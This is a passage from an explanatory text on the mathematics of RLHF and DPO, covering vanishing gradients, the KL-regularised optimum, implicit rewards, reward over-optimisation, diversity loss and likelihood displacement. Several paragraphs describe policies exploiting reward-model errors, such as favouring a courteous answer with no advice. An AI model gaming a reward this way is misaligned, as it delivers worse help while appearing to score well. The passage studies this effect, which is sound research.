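|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.001 | About 500 | 4 |
| 0.000001 | About 500,000 | 8 |

The policy gradient moves a response's logit in proportion to how often the model writes that response, so improbable responses get the smallest corrections, whereas in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they get the largest.

With real sampling, progress on a rare response comes in jumps. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, about one in 15,600 groups of 64 samples contains it. When it does appear and the other 63 responses fail equally, GRPO gives it a large advantage of 7.9 and gives each failure −0.13. If all 64 responses to a prompt fail equally, the prompt gives no signal.

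Shao and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in their finished model, which solved 51.7% of the problems on the MATH benchmark, up from 46.8% before reinforcement learning. When they sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often than before, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer did not rise. The training seems to have made the model write correct answers more often on problems where it could already find them. Shao and colleagues suspected that their simple sampling method was partly responsible and planned to try methods that explore more widely, so this may not be a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

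### When all the responses score about the same

A policy can also get stuck on responses that it writes all the time. If every likely response to a prompt gets the same score, each advantage is zero, however poor the score is. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For a prompt x, with rewards between −1 and 1,

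‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ · STD(x)^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward on that prompt, and the left side is the size of its gradient. L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how strongly the logits can respond to a change in the weights, and STD(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards for the policy's responses. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth, the limit on the gradient falls to a quarter. The average reward doesn't appear on the right side, so the gradient is as small when all the responses are equally bad as when they are all equally good.

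Razin and colleagues extended the result to PPO, with an extra term for the distance between the current policy and the one that generated the samples. This term is zero at the start of each round. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so a wide spread of rewards doesn't guarantee a large one. The theorem also implies that in RLHF, a policy could learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, if the model's scores for the policy's usual responses are close together.

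Common optimisers rescale the gradient of a whole batch at once, so prompts with a wide spread of rewards still dominate the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards separately, which the 2023 theorem doesn't cover. Dividing enlarges small differences between scores, but it can't help when the scores are identical. If all the responses are poor, it mostly enlarges the differences between them.

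To see how often the problem arises, Razin and colleagues used the seven datasets of a benchmark called GRUE. They trained two small language models from before the chat era, GPT-2 and T5-base, either with PPO or with SFT on the correct answers. For 5,000 prompts from each dataset, they estimated the spread of rewards from ten responses per prompt. Three datasets had many prompts on which the original model's rewards were low and almost all the same. These are the average rewards on the training prompts for those three datasets and two others:

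| Dataset | Task | Original model | After PPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Answer a question about a text | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | Describe a table in one sentence | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | Write a sentence with given words | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| DailyDialog | Continue a conversation | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | Continue a film review | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

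Each dataset has its own kind of reward, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The first three rows are the datasets with many such prompts. On NarrativeQA, PPO did not increase the reward, while SFT more than quadrupled it. On the last two rows, PPO did slightly better than SFT. The difference has to do with how base models continue text. Given a passage and a question, the original model often continued the text instead of answering, as in the toothache list. None of its likely continuations answered the question, so they all scored badly. For a film review, the task is only to continue the text, which a base model already does.

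The effect also appears in individual prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the original spread of a prompt's rewards and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO but only 0.05 for SFT. On IMDB, the correlation was 0.72 for both, because most prompts with a narrow spread already had high rewards and little room to improve.

These results might arise only because ten or even a thousand samples miss the good responses, in which case training with the exact gradient would work. To test this, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They used three small networks, two for images and one for text. First they trained each network to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for every example. Then they made one label correct, with a reward of 1, and gave all the others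 −1. For 10% of the examples, the correct label was one to which the network had learned to assign a low probability. Policy gradient training did well on the other 90% but did not reach a high reward on that 10%, even after 5,000 passes through the data. SFT quickly reached the maximum on both groups. The result was the same when a wrong label earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a low starting reward was not the cause.

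The researchers also proved that, for a simple linear model, the time the policy gradient needs to make the correct label the most likely one grows at least as fast as 1/STD². With SFT, that time grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/STD. The two-response table above shows the same pattern.

On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues tried the usual remedies of higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output, but none of these runs beat the reward of 0.101 from the default settings. Running SFT before PPO gave 0.537, more than SFT alone. When the SFT stage used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps, the final reward was still 96% of that reached after a full SFT stage. A little imitation is enough to get some good responses into the samples, and reinforcement can then make them common. This is one reason developers run SFT before RLHF.

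These effects may be larger or smaller in current chat models, because the experiments used small models and none of the rewards came from human ratings. Base models now see many questions with proper answers before fine-tuning begins, so there should be fewer prompts to which they give only bad responses. The theorem applies to models of any size, though, and a model still produces a group of equally wrong answers when a prompt is too hard for it.

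## Which output distribution is the training aiming for?

If the only goal were to maximise expected reward, the best policy would always give the top-scoring response to a prompt. In the toothache example, the dentist answer has reward 1 and the other two have 0, so the expected reward keeps rising until the dentist answer has probability 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward model, because variety doesn't increase expected reward. The paper lists studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward made the text less fluent and less varied.

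RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty included, the best policy has an exact formula.

### Reward minus a penalty

For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the model after SFT, and β sets the price of drifting from it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are:

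KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The table compares three policies for the toothache prompt at β = 1, with reference probabilities of 0.5 for clove oil, 0.3 for the dentist and 0.2 for the pliers.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
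| Dentist answer 53.8% of the time | 0.538 | 0.122 | 0.416 |
| Dentist answer every time | 1.000 | 1.204 | −0.204 |

The third policy earns the full reward but loses more than that to the penalty.

During training, the program subtracts β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) from the score of each response the policy writes. If the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response's score drops by 0.693 at β = 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps them varied.

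### The optimum is a reweighting of the reference model

The second policy in the table is the best one possible at β = 1. In general, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short proof. The first step is to put the reward and the penalty under one sum:

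J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z(x) · π*(y|x), so

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. The formula is older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005), and adds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

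These are the optimal probabilities for the toothache prompt:

| Response | Reference | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clove oil" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.330 | 0.171 |
| "See a dentist this week" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.760 |
| "lol just get the pliers" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.069 |

At β = 1, the dentist answer's weight grows from 0.3 to 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815, while the other two stay at 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.515 gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the multiplier, from 2.718 to 7.389. The clove oil and pliers answers have the same reward, so the clove oil answer is 2.5 times as likely as the pliers answer in all three distributions.

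For any two responses A and B, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

In the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that a rater prefers A to B. At β = 1, the optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by the raters' odds. If 73.1% of raters prefer A, that factor is 2.7. At β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies by the square of the raters' odds, so the factor is 7.4.

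A reward of 1 does little for a rare response unless β is small. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million, and every other response has reward 0. At the optimum, the response's probability is 2.7 in a million with β = 1, 7.4 in a million with β = 0.5, and about 2% with β = 0.1. It needs a reward of 13.8 times β to become as likely as all the others together. At β = 1, a reward gap that large means only one rater in a million would choose the other response, which a few hundred thousand ratings could hardly establish. In theory, a much smaller β would make the response this likely with a smaller reward, but the policy would first have to write the response during training. Researchers disagree about what this means for new abilities.

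### Rewards as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. In the toothache example with β = 1, the probability of the dentist answer rises from 0.3 to 0.538. A larger β makes the evidence count for less, so a strong penalty means a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains.

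On this view, choosing a target distribution and getting a model to match it are separate steps, and either can go wrong. A developer can reach some targets without changing the model's weights. Suppose the developer wants a model that never swears but otherwise behaves as before. The target gives every response with a swear word zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A program can produce exactly this distribution by sampling from the original model and discarding any response with a swear word.

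Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Maximising reward alone makes the text degenerate, while some methods that move a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. They admit that the Bayesian account is preliminary. It doesn't explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and it gives little guidance on settings such as β.

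### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Any policy is the optimum for some reward, so they solved for that reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would take a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it drops out. Replacing π* with the policy in training turns the reward model's loss from earlier, −log σ(r_w − r_l), into the DPO loss:

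L = −log σ( β log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) )

As before, w is the preferred response and l the rejected one. Training uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to these two responses, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones. The implicit reward, r̂(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began.

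The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) [ ∇log π(w|x) − ∇log π(l|x) ]

Each update moves the weights in the direction of the bracketed term, which has the same form as a policy gradient update with an advantage of 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so the preferred response can lose probability if the rejected one loses more.

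The weight σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) shrinks as training raises the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. The table shows this for β = 0.1. Its first column gives the factor by which those odds have grown since training began.

| Growth in the odds | r̂_w − r̂_l | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 1.38 | 0.20 |
| 1 billion | 2.07 | 0.11 |
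| 1 trillion | 2.76 | 0.06 |

The extreme numbers in the first column can result from small changes in each token's probability, because responses are long. If both responses have 200 tokens, the odds grow a billionfold when each token of the preferred response becomes about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

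"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and its responses were as good as PPO's or better in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### The implicit reward as a judge

In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a separate reward model. With limited data, the two can learn different things from the same ratings. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares them directly. The researchers started from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, and trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each, using the same pairs and the same loss. This is how often each kind gave the preferred response the higher reward after training on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset:

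| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did worse on chat but better on mathematics and code. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on mathematics, and the two kinds of reward were equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, at about 97%. On another set of mathematics problems, the explicit reward reached 98.8%, while the implicit one got 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

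The proposed explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores the list of numbers that the network computes for a whole response, and paraphrases tend to have similar lists. The implicit reward is calculated from token probabilities. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first token of an answer, "Sure" can become less likely, even though it means the same thing.

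In a smaller experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both always did so on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models still always preferred agreement, but the implicit ones preferred it only about 2% of the time.

Others had suggested a different explanation, that an implicit reward model's task is harder because it must also be able to write good responses. To test this, the researchers trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward models picked out the valid routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any.

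The results may help explain why some groups have found DPO weaker than RLHF. But these results measure how well a model ranks responses it didn't write, and a model can rank responses poorly and still write good ones.

### Why training doesn't reach the optimum

Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, so it can end before the policy reaches π*. Two steps of size 1 on the toothache logits, with β = 1, raise the dentist answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.374 and then to 0.432, but its probability under π* is 0.538. A real policy may not be able to reach π* at all, because the same weights produce the probabilities for every prompt. With DPO, if a pair has only one rating, the pair's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities grows, so that rating doesn't define a finite optimum.

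Stopping early can be an advantage, because the reward model makes mistakes and the formula magnifies them. Suppose that one time in 10,000 the reference model answers the toothache question with a long, courteous text that contains no advice. Its true value is 0, but the reward model likes courtesy and gives it a 5. The other rewards are correct. These are the optimal policies for different values of β:

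| β | Dentist answer | Courteous answer | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 0.01% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 53% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 99.96% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the reward model's average score keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then falls to almost nothing. This is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage where further gains in the measured reward reduce the true reward.

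Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in real training runs. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model as a stand-in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained policies against those, and then used the large model to measure the true reward. In the reinforcement learning runs, the true reward R followed

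R = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and training beyond that point makes the policy worse. Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true reward and milder over-optimisation. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

Random errors alone would not make true quality fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality, half of any gain in the score is real, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have a different form or that another mechanism was also at work. Errors concentrated on unusual responses, like the courteous one above, would be enough to cause the fall.

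In these experiments, policies trained with the KL penalty had no higher true reward than policies trained without it at the same distance from the starting model. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their other settings. The stand-in rater was also more consistent than people are, because it always chose the response it scored higher.

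DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward for DPO and similar methods, and found that Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the results well. Researchers still can't say exactly how many ratings it takes to push the peak back by a given amount. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes, Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear formula for its effect.

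### Narrower answers

A model usually gives less varied answers after preference fine-tuning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, cite several earlier reports of this, including *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, adds that a base model's probability for an answer is often close to the fraction of such answers that are right, and that RLHF can destroy this match.

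The optimum can be very narrow, even though developers use the KL penalty partly to preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that small differences in reward become huge differences in probability when β is small. At β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 more than another response multiplies a response's probability relative to the other by about 22,000. If two correct answers have equal rewards but reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.003, the first is 100 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare answers to make up for their low starting probability. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this increased variety without reducing quality.

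Training may produce a narrower range of answers than the optimal policy π* would. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid, and a network that can't match π* exactly. Suppose the choice is between a varied policy with 97% valid answers and a KL divergence of 2, and a repetitive one with 99% valid answers and a divergence of 8. At β = 0.01, the varied policy scores higher on the objective, 0.95 to 0.91. At β = 0.001, the repetitive one scores higher, 0.982 to 0.968. The argument is theoretical and predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

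Zhang and colleagues put part of the blame on the ratings. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward contains a bonus for typical text, which Zhang and colleagues model as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

plus a noise term. The base model's probability serves as the measure of typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

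π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the bias raises their probabilities to the power γ, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole responses. Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, γ is 2 and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With β = 0.1, γ is 6 and the most typical joke's probability rises to 0.95. Without the bias, the three jokes would keep their original probabilities.

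To look for the bias in real ratings, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each ±0.07. These estimates use log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they don't translate directly into a value of γ. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the preference for typical text may be a preference for clearer writing.

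Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. When the researchers asked models to name a US state, the models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. When they instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over states, its answers, averaged together, closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text.

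The probabilities may not be the important part of the prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original version of this prompt with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 68.6% with the original prompt and 89.8% with the plain request. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 79.2% and 88.6%. The comparison suggests that much of a model's variety survives preference fine-tuning and that asking for a list can bring it out, but it doesn't test whether raters prefer typical text.

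## Why does a rating on one answer change other answers?

A policy's answers to different prompts all depend on the same weights, as a reward model's scores do, so an update that changes the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

### A model with two weights

Suppose that a model's answers differ only in whether they hedge, with a phrase such as "it's hard to say". For a prompt x, the probability of a hedged answer is

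P(hedged) = σ(w · φ(x))

where w holds the two weights and φ(x) is a pair of numbers that describes the prompt. The first number is 1 if the prompt is about health and 0 if it isn't. The second is 1 if the prompt asks for a prediction, −1 if it asks for an established fact, and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero, so the model hedges half the time on every prompt.

A rater compares two answers to "Will my toothache be gone by Friday?", for which φ = (1, 1), and prefers the hedged one. One step of size 1 on the log-probability of the hedged answer adds (1 − 0.5) × (1, 1) to the weights, so w becomes (0.5, 0.5). DPO with β = 1 would take the same first step. The model now hedges at these rates:

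| Prompt | φ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will my toothache be gone by Friday?" | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| "What should I do about a toothache?" | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| "Will it rain on Friday?" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| "How many teeth does an adult have?" | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.378 |

Only the first prompt had a rating. Every other prompt's logit moved by 0.5 times the dot product of its φ with (1, 1). That dot product is 1 for the second and third prompts, 0 for the fourth and −1 for the last. The fourth prompt, about teeth, shares a topic with the rated prompt but asks for a fact, and the two effects cancel. The model also hedges less on the last prompt, about the capital of Australia, although the rater never considered that question.

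One comparison can't show whether the rater cared about health or about predictions, but a second one can. If the rater prefers the plain answer for the question "What should I do about a toothache?", the next step moves w to (−0.122, 0.5). The model then hedges on the toothache question 46.9% of the time and still hedges on the rain question 62.2% of the time.

If we start again from zero and reward hedging on two different prompts, "What should I do about a toothache?" and then "Will it rain on Friday?", the first step adds (0.5, 0) to the weights and the second adds (0, 0.5). The weights are again w = (0.5, 0.5). The two models are identical although they had no training prompt in common, so nobody could work out from the weights which prompts had been rated.

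Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied something close to this in a real language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained only its last layer, so the list of numbers that goes into that layer corresponds to φ. They used DPO to teach the model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if it would say a given statement. The statements came from Anthropic's Persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each personality trait or belief and 500 that go against it.

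Im and Li proved that when DPO trains several traits together, the first update is proportional to the average of a set of differences, one for each trait. Each difference is the average list for the statements that should get a "Yes" minus the average list for those that should get a "No". A single statement therefore affects that update only through an average, and many other sets of statements would give the same update.

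Traits with large differences dominate the average. If the differences for two traits are (3, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (1.5, 0.5). The dot product of this average with the first difference is 4.5, and with the second it is 0.5, so the first trait improves nine times as much, even if both have the same number of examples. In the experiments, the loss fell faster for traits whose two kinds of statement were further apart, including when the researchers trained traits in pairs. The model could therefore learn one preference much sooner than another even if raters were equally consistent about both.

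### What counts as similar

In a full network, training changes the lists as well as the last layer, so there is no fixed φ. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a more general formula. After one update on a prompt x_u with target y_u, the log-probabilities for another prompt x_o change by approximately

Δ log π(y|x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

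G is the error on the training example. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. It shrinks as the prediction improves.

K carries that error over to the other prompt. It is a matrix that multiplies two sets of derivatives:

K(x_o, x_u) = (∂z(x_o)/∂θ) (∂z(x_u)/∂θ)ᵀ

The first set measures how the logits for x_o respond to each weight, and the second does the same for x_u. K, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, is close to zero if the two prompts' logits depend on different weights. If they depend on the same weights in similar ways, K is large and training on one prompt strongly affects the other.

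A turns changes in the logits into changes in log-probability. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so A subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes A as a centring operation.

In the two-weight model, K is the dot product of the two φs. For the rated toothache question, K is 2, A is 0.5 and G is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that the log-probability of hedging rises by 0.050, and the exact rise is 0.049. With a step size of 1, it predicts a rise of 0.5, but the exact rise is 0.380, so the formula is only reliable for small steps.

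K measures similarity in terms of the network's weights, which doesn't always match what a person would call similar. It often does for handwritten digits. When Ren trained a network on an image of a 4, the label "4" also became more likely for an image of a 9, but its probability hardly changed for a 0. The match is less close for text. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, training on one response written by ChatGPT strongly affected other ChatGPT responses, regardless of their meaning.

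For a language model, K compares a prompt and response together with another prompt and response. The formula can therefore also describe how training on one response affects a different response to the same prompt. With DPO, each pair has two effects of opposite sign:

Δ log π(y|x_o) ≈ −η · A · (K_w G_w − K_l G_l)

K_w measures how similar a response is to the preferred response w, and K_l measures how similar it is to the rejected response l. Training pushes up the probability of an unrated response if it resembles the preferred one and pushes it down if it resembles the rejected one.

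The formula covers a single update. To apply it to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. K may grow or shrink, as long as ranking the other examples by how strongly they are influenced gives about the same order. They checked this directly on a small network for handwritten digits over 1,000 passes through the data. The size of K changed a lot, but the order mostly settled after an early, messy phase.

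Calculating K for a language model takes far too much computation, so Ren and Sutherland tracked a lower bound, calculated from the observed changes in probability. The bound was fairly stable during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but this is weaker evidence because K could still vary above it. The analysis applies to DPO whether the responses come from the policy or from elsewhere. It relies on the stability assumption and on teacher forcing, in which the network reads a given response and predicts each token from the ones before it. They therefore say that it doesn't apply directly to PPO, although it still works if the implementation uses teacher forcing.

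### Following responses outside the training set

Ren and Sutherland tested these ideas on four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They took 5,000 random examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then DPO on the pairs. For 500 of the prompts they prepared other responses, including paraphrases, answers to different questions and shuffled words. During training, they regularly measured how likely the model was to give each of these responses.

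| Response to the prompt | During supervised fine-tuning | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Rises throughout | Falls slowly |
| ChatGPT rewrites of it | Rise a little, then fall | Fall faster than the preferred response |
| Rejected response | Rises a little, then falls | Falls fastest |
| ChatGPT rewrites of it | Rise a little, then fall | Fall, but less than the rejected response |
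| Preferred response to another training question | Rises, but more slowly | Falls |
| The preferred response with its words shuffled | Falls from the start | Falls |

In the second column, similar responses get an upward push through K, but the probability that the preferred response gains has to come from the others. As the model learns the training examples, G shrinks and the upward push weakens, so the similar responses start to become less likely. Shuffled words have little in common with normal English, so their probability only falls.

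The fifth row shows an unwanted side effect, in which the model became more likely to answer one question with the preferred response to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model takes a phrase or fact from one context and uses it in another where it is wrong.

In the last column, the ratings also affect wordings that the raters never saw. ChatGPT rewrites of the preferred response lost less probability than rewrites of the rejected one, although neither appeared in training. But some of the rewrites keep the format and change the meaning, so similar meaning alone doesn't explain the spread. During supervised fine-tuning, the model usually assigned higher probability to rewrites that kept the format than to those that kept the meaning.

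Every response in the last column became less likely, including the preferred one, so the probability must have shifted to responses that aren't in the column.

### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model has four possible answers to the toothache prompt, and one update pushes down the last of them with a step size of 1:

| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See a dentist this week" | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
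| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| "Clove oil" | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| "lol just get the pliers" | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The update reverses the usual gradient, so each other answer's logit rises by that answer's probability. The dentist answer's logit rises most because that answer was already the most likely. After softmax, an answer's probability increases only if its logit rises by more than about 0.56 in this example, and the dentist answer is the only one that meets this threshold. Its probability rises by 0.103, of which 0.008 comes from the pliers answer. The rest comes from the pharmacist and clove oil answers, which nobody had objected to.

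Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that when an update pushes down one option in a simple classifier with fixed features, that option always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. What happens to the remaining options depends on the starting probabilities. If all the options start out equally likely, the others share the gain equally. If one of the others dominates, it gains probability and all the rest lose it. The effect is strongest when the option being pushed down was already very unlikely.

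Language models are prone to this because they give nearly all the probability to a few tokens at most positions in a text. To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland checked which token the model rated most likely at each position in the preferred response. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. The log-probability of the preferred responses had risen more slowly during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

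DPO raised the probability of the tokens that were already most likely, whether or not they made a good answer. This could explain why long DPO training sometimes makes models repeat phrases. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the effect worse because it concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer tokens.

The four-answer example leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer. If both answers in a pair are single tokens and only the logits move, the predicted probabilities in the two gradients cancel. The update then raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's, and leaves the others unchanged, so the preferred token always gains probability. This gain is less certain for longer responses, because once they differ, the model is predicting their tokens in different contexts. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when those contexts are dissimilar,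 but they leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

Training can make the preferred answer less likely, even when each answer is a single token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It comes from how a network computes its logits. Each token has its own list of numbers, and its logit is the dot product of that list with the final list the network produces for the prompt. Training changes the final list, which changes the logits of all the tokens at once.

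Here is a made-up case in which every list has only one number, running from strong denial to agreement. "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the network's final number in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = 1. That is also the direction of "Yes". Suppose each update moves it by 1:

| Token | Before | After one update | After two updates |
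|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | 0.677 | 0.237 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.294 | 0.760 |

Training lowers the loss by making "No" more likely relative to "Never", from 8.5 times as likely at the start to 63 times after two updates. But the model now usually answers "Yes". In a real network, the tokens' own lists have thousands of numbers and also change during training, which helps the preferred token.

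Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used prompts from the Persona dataset that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with a single-token answer. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
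|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
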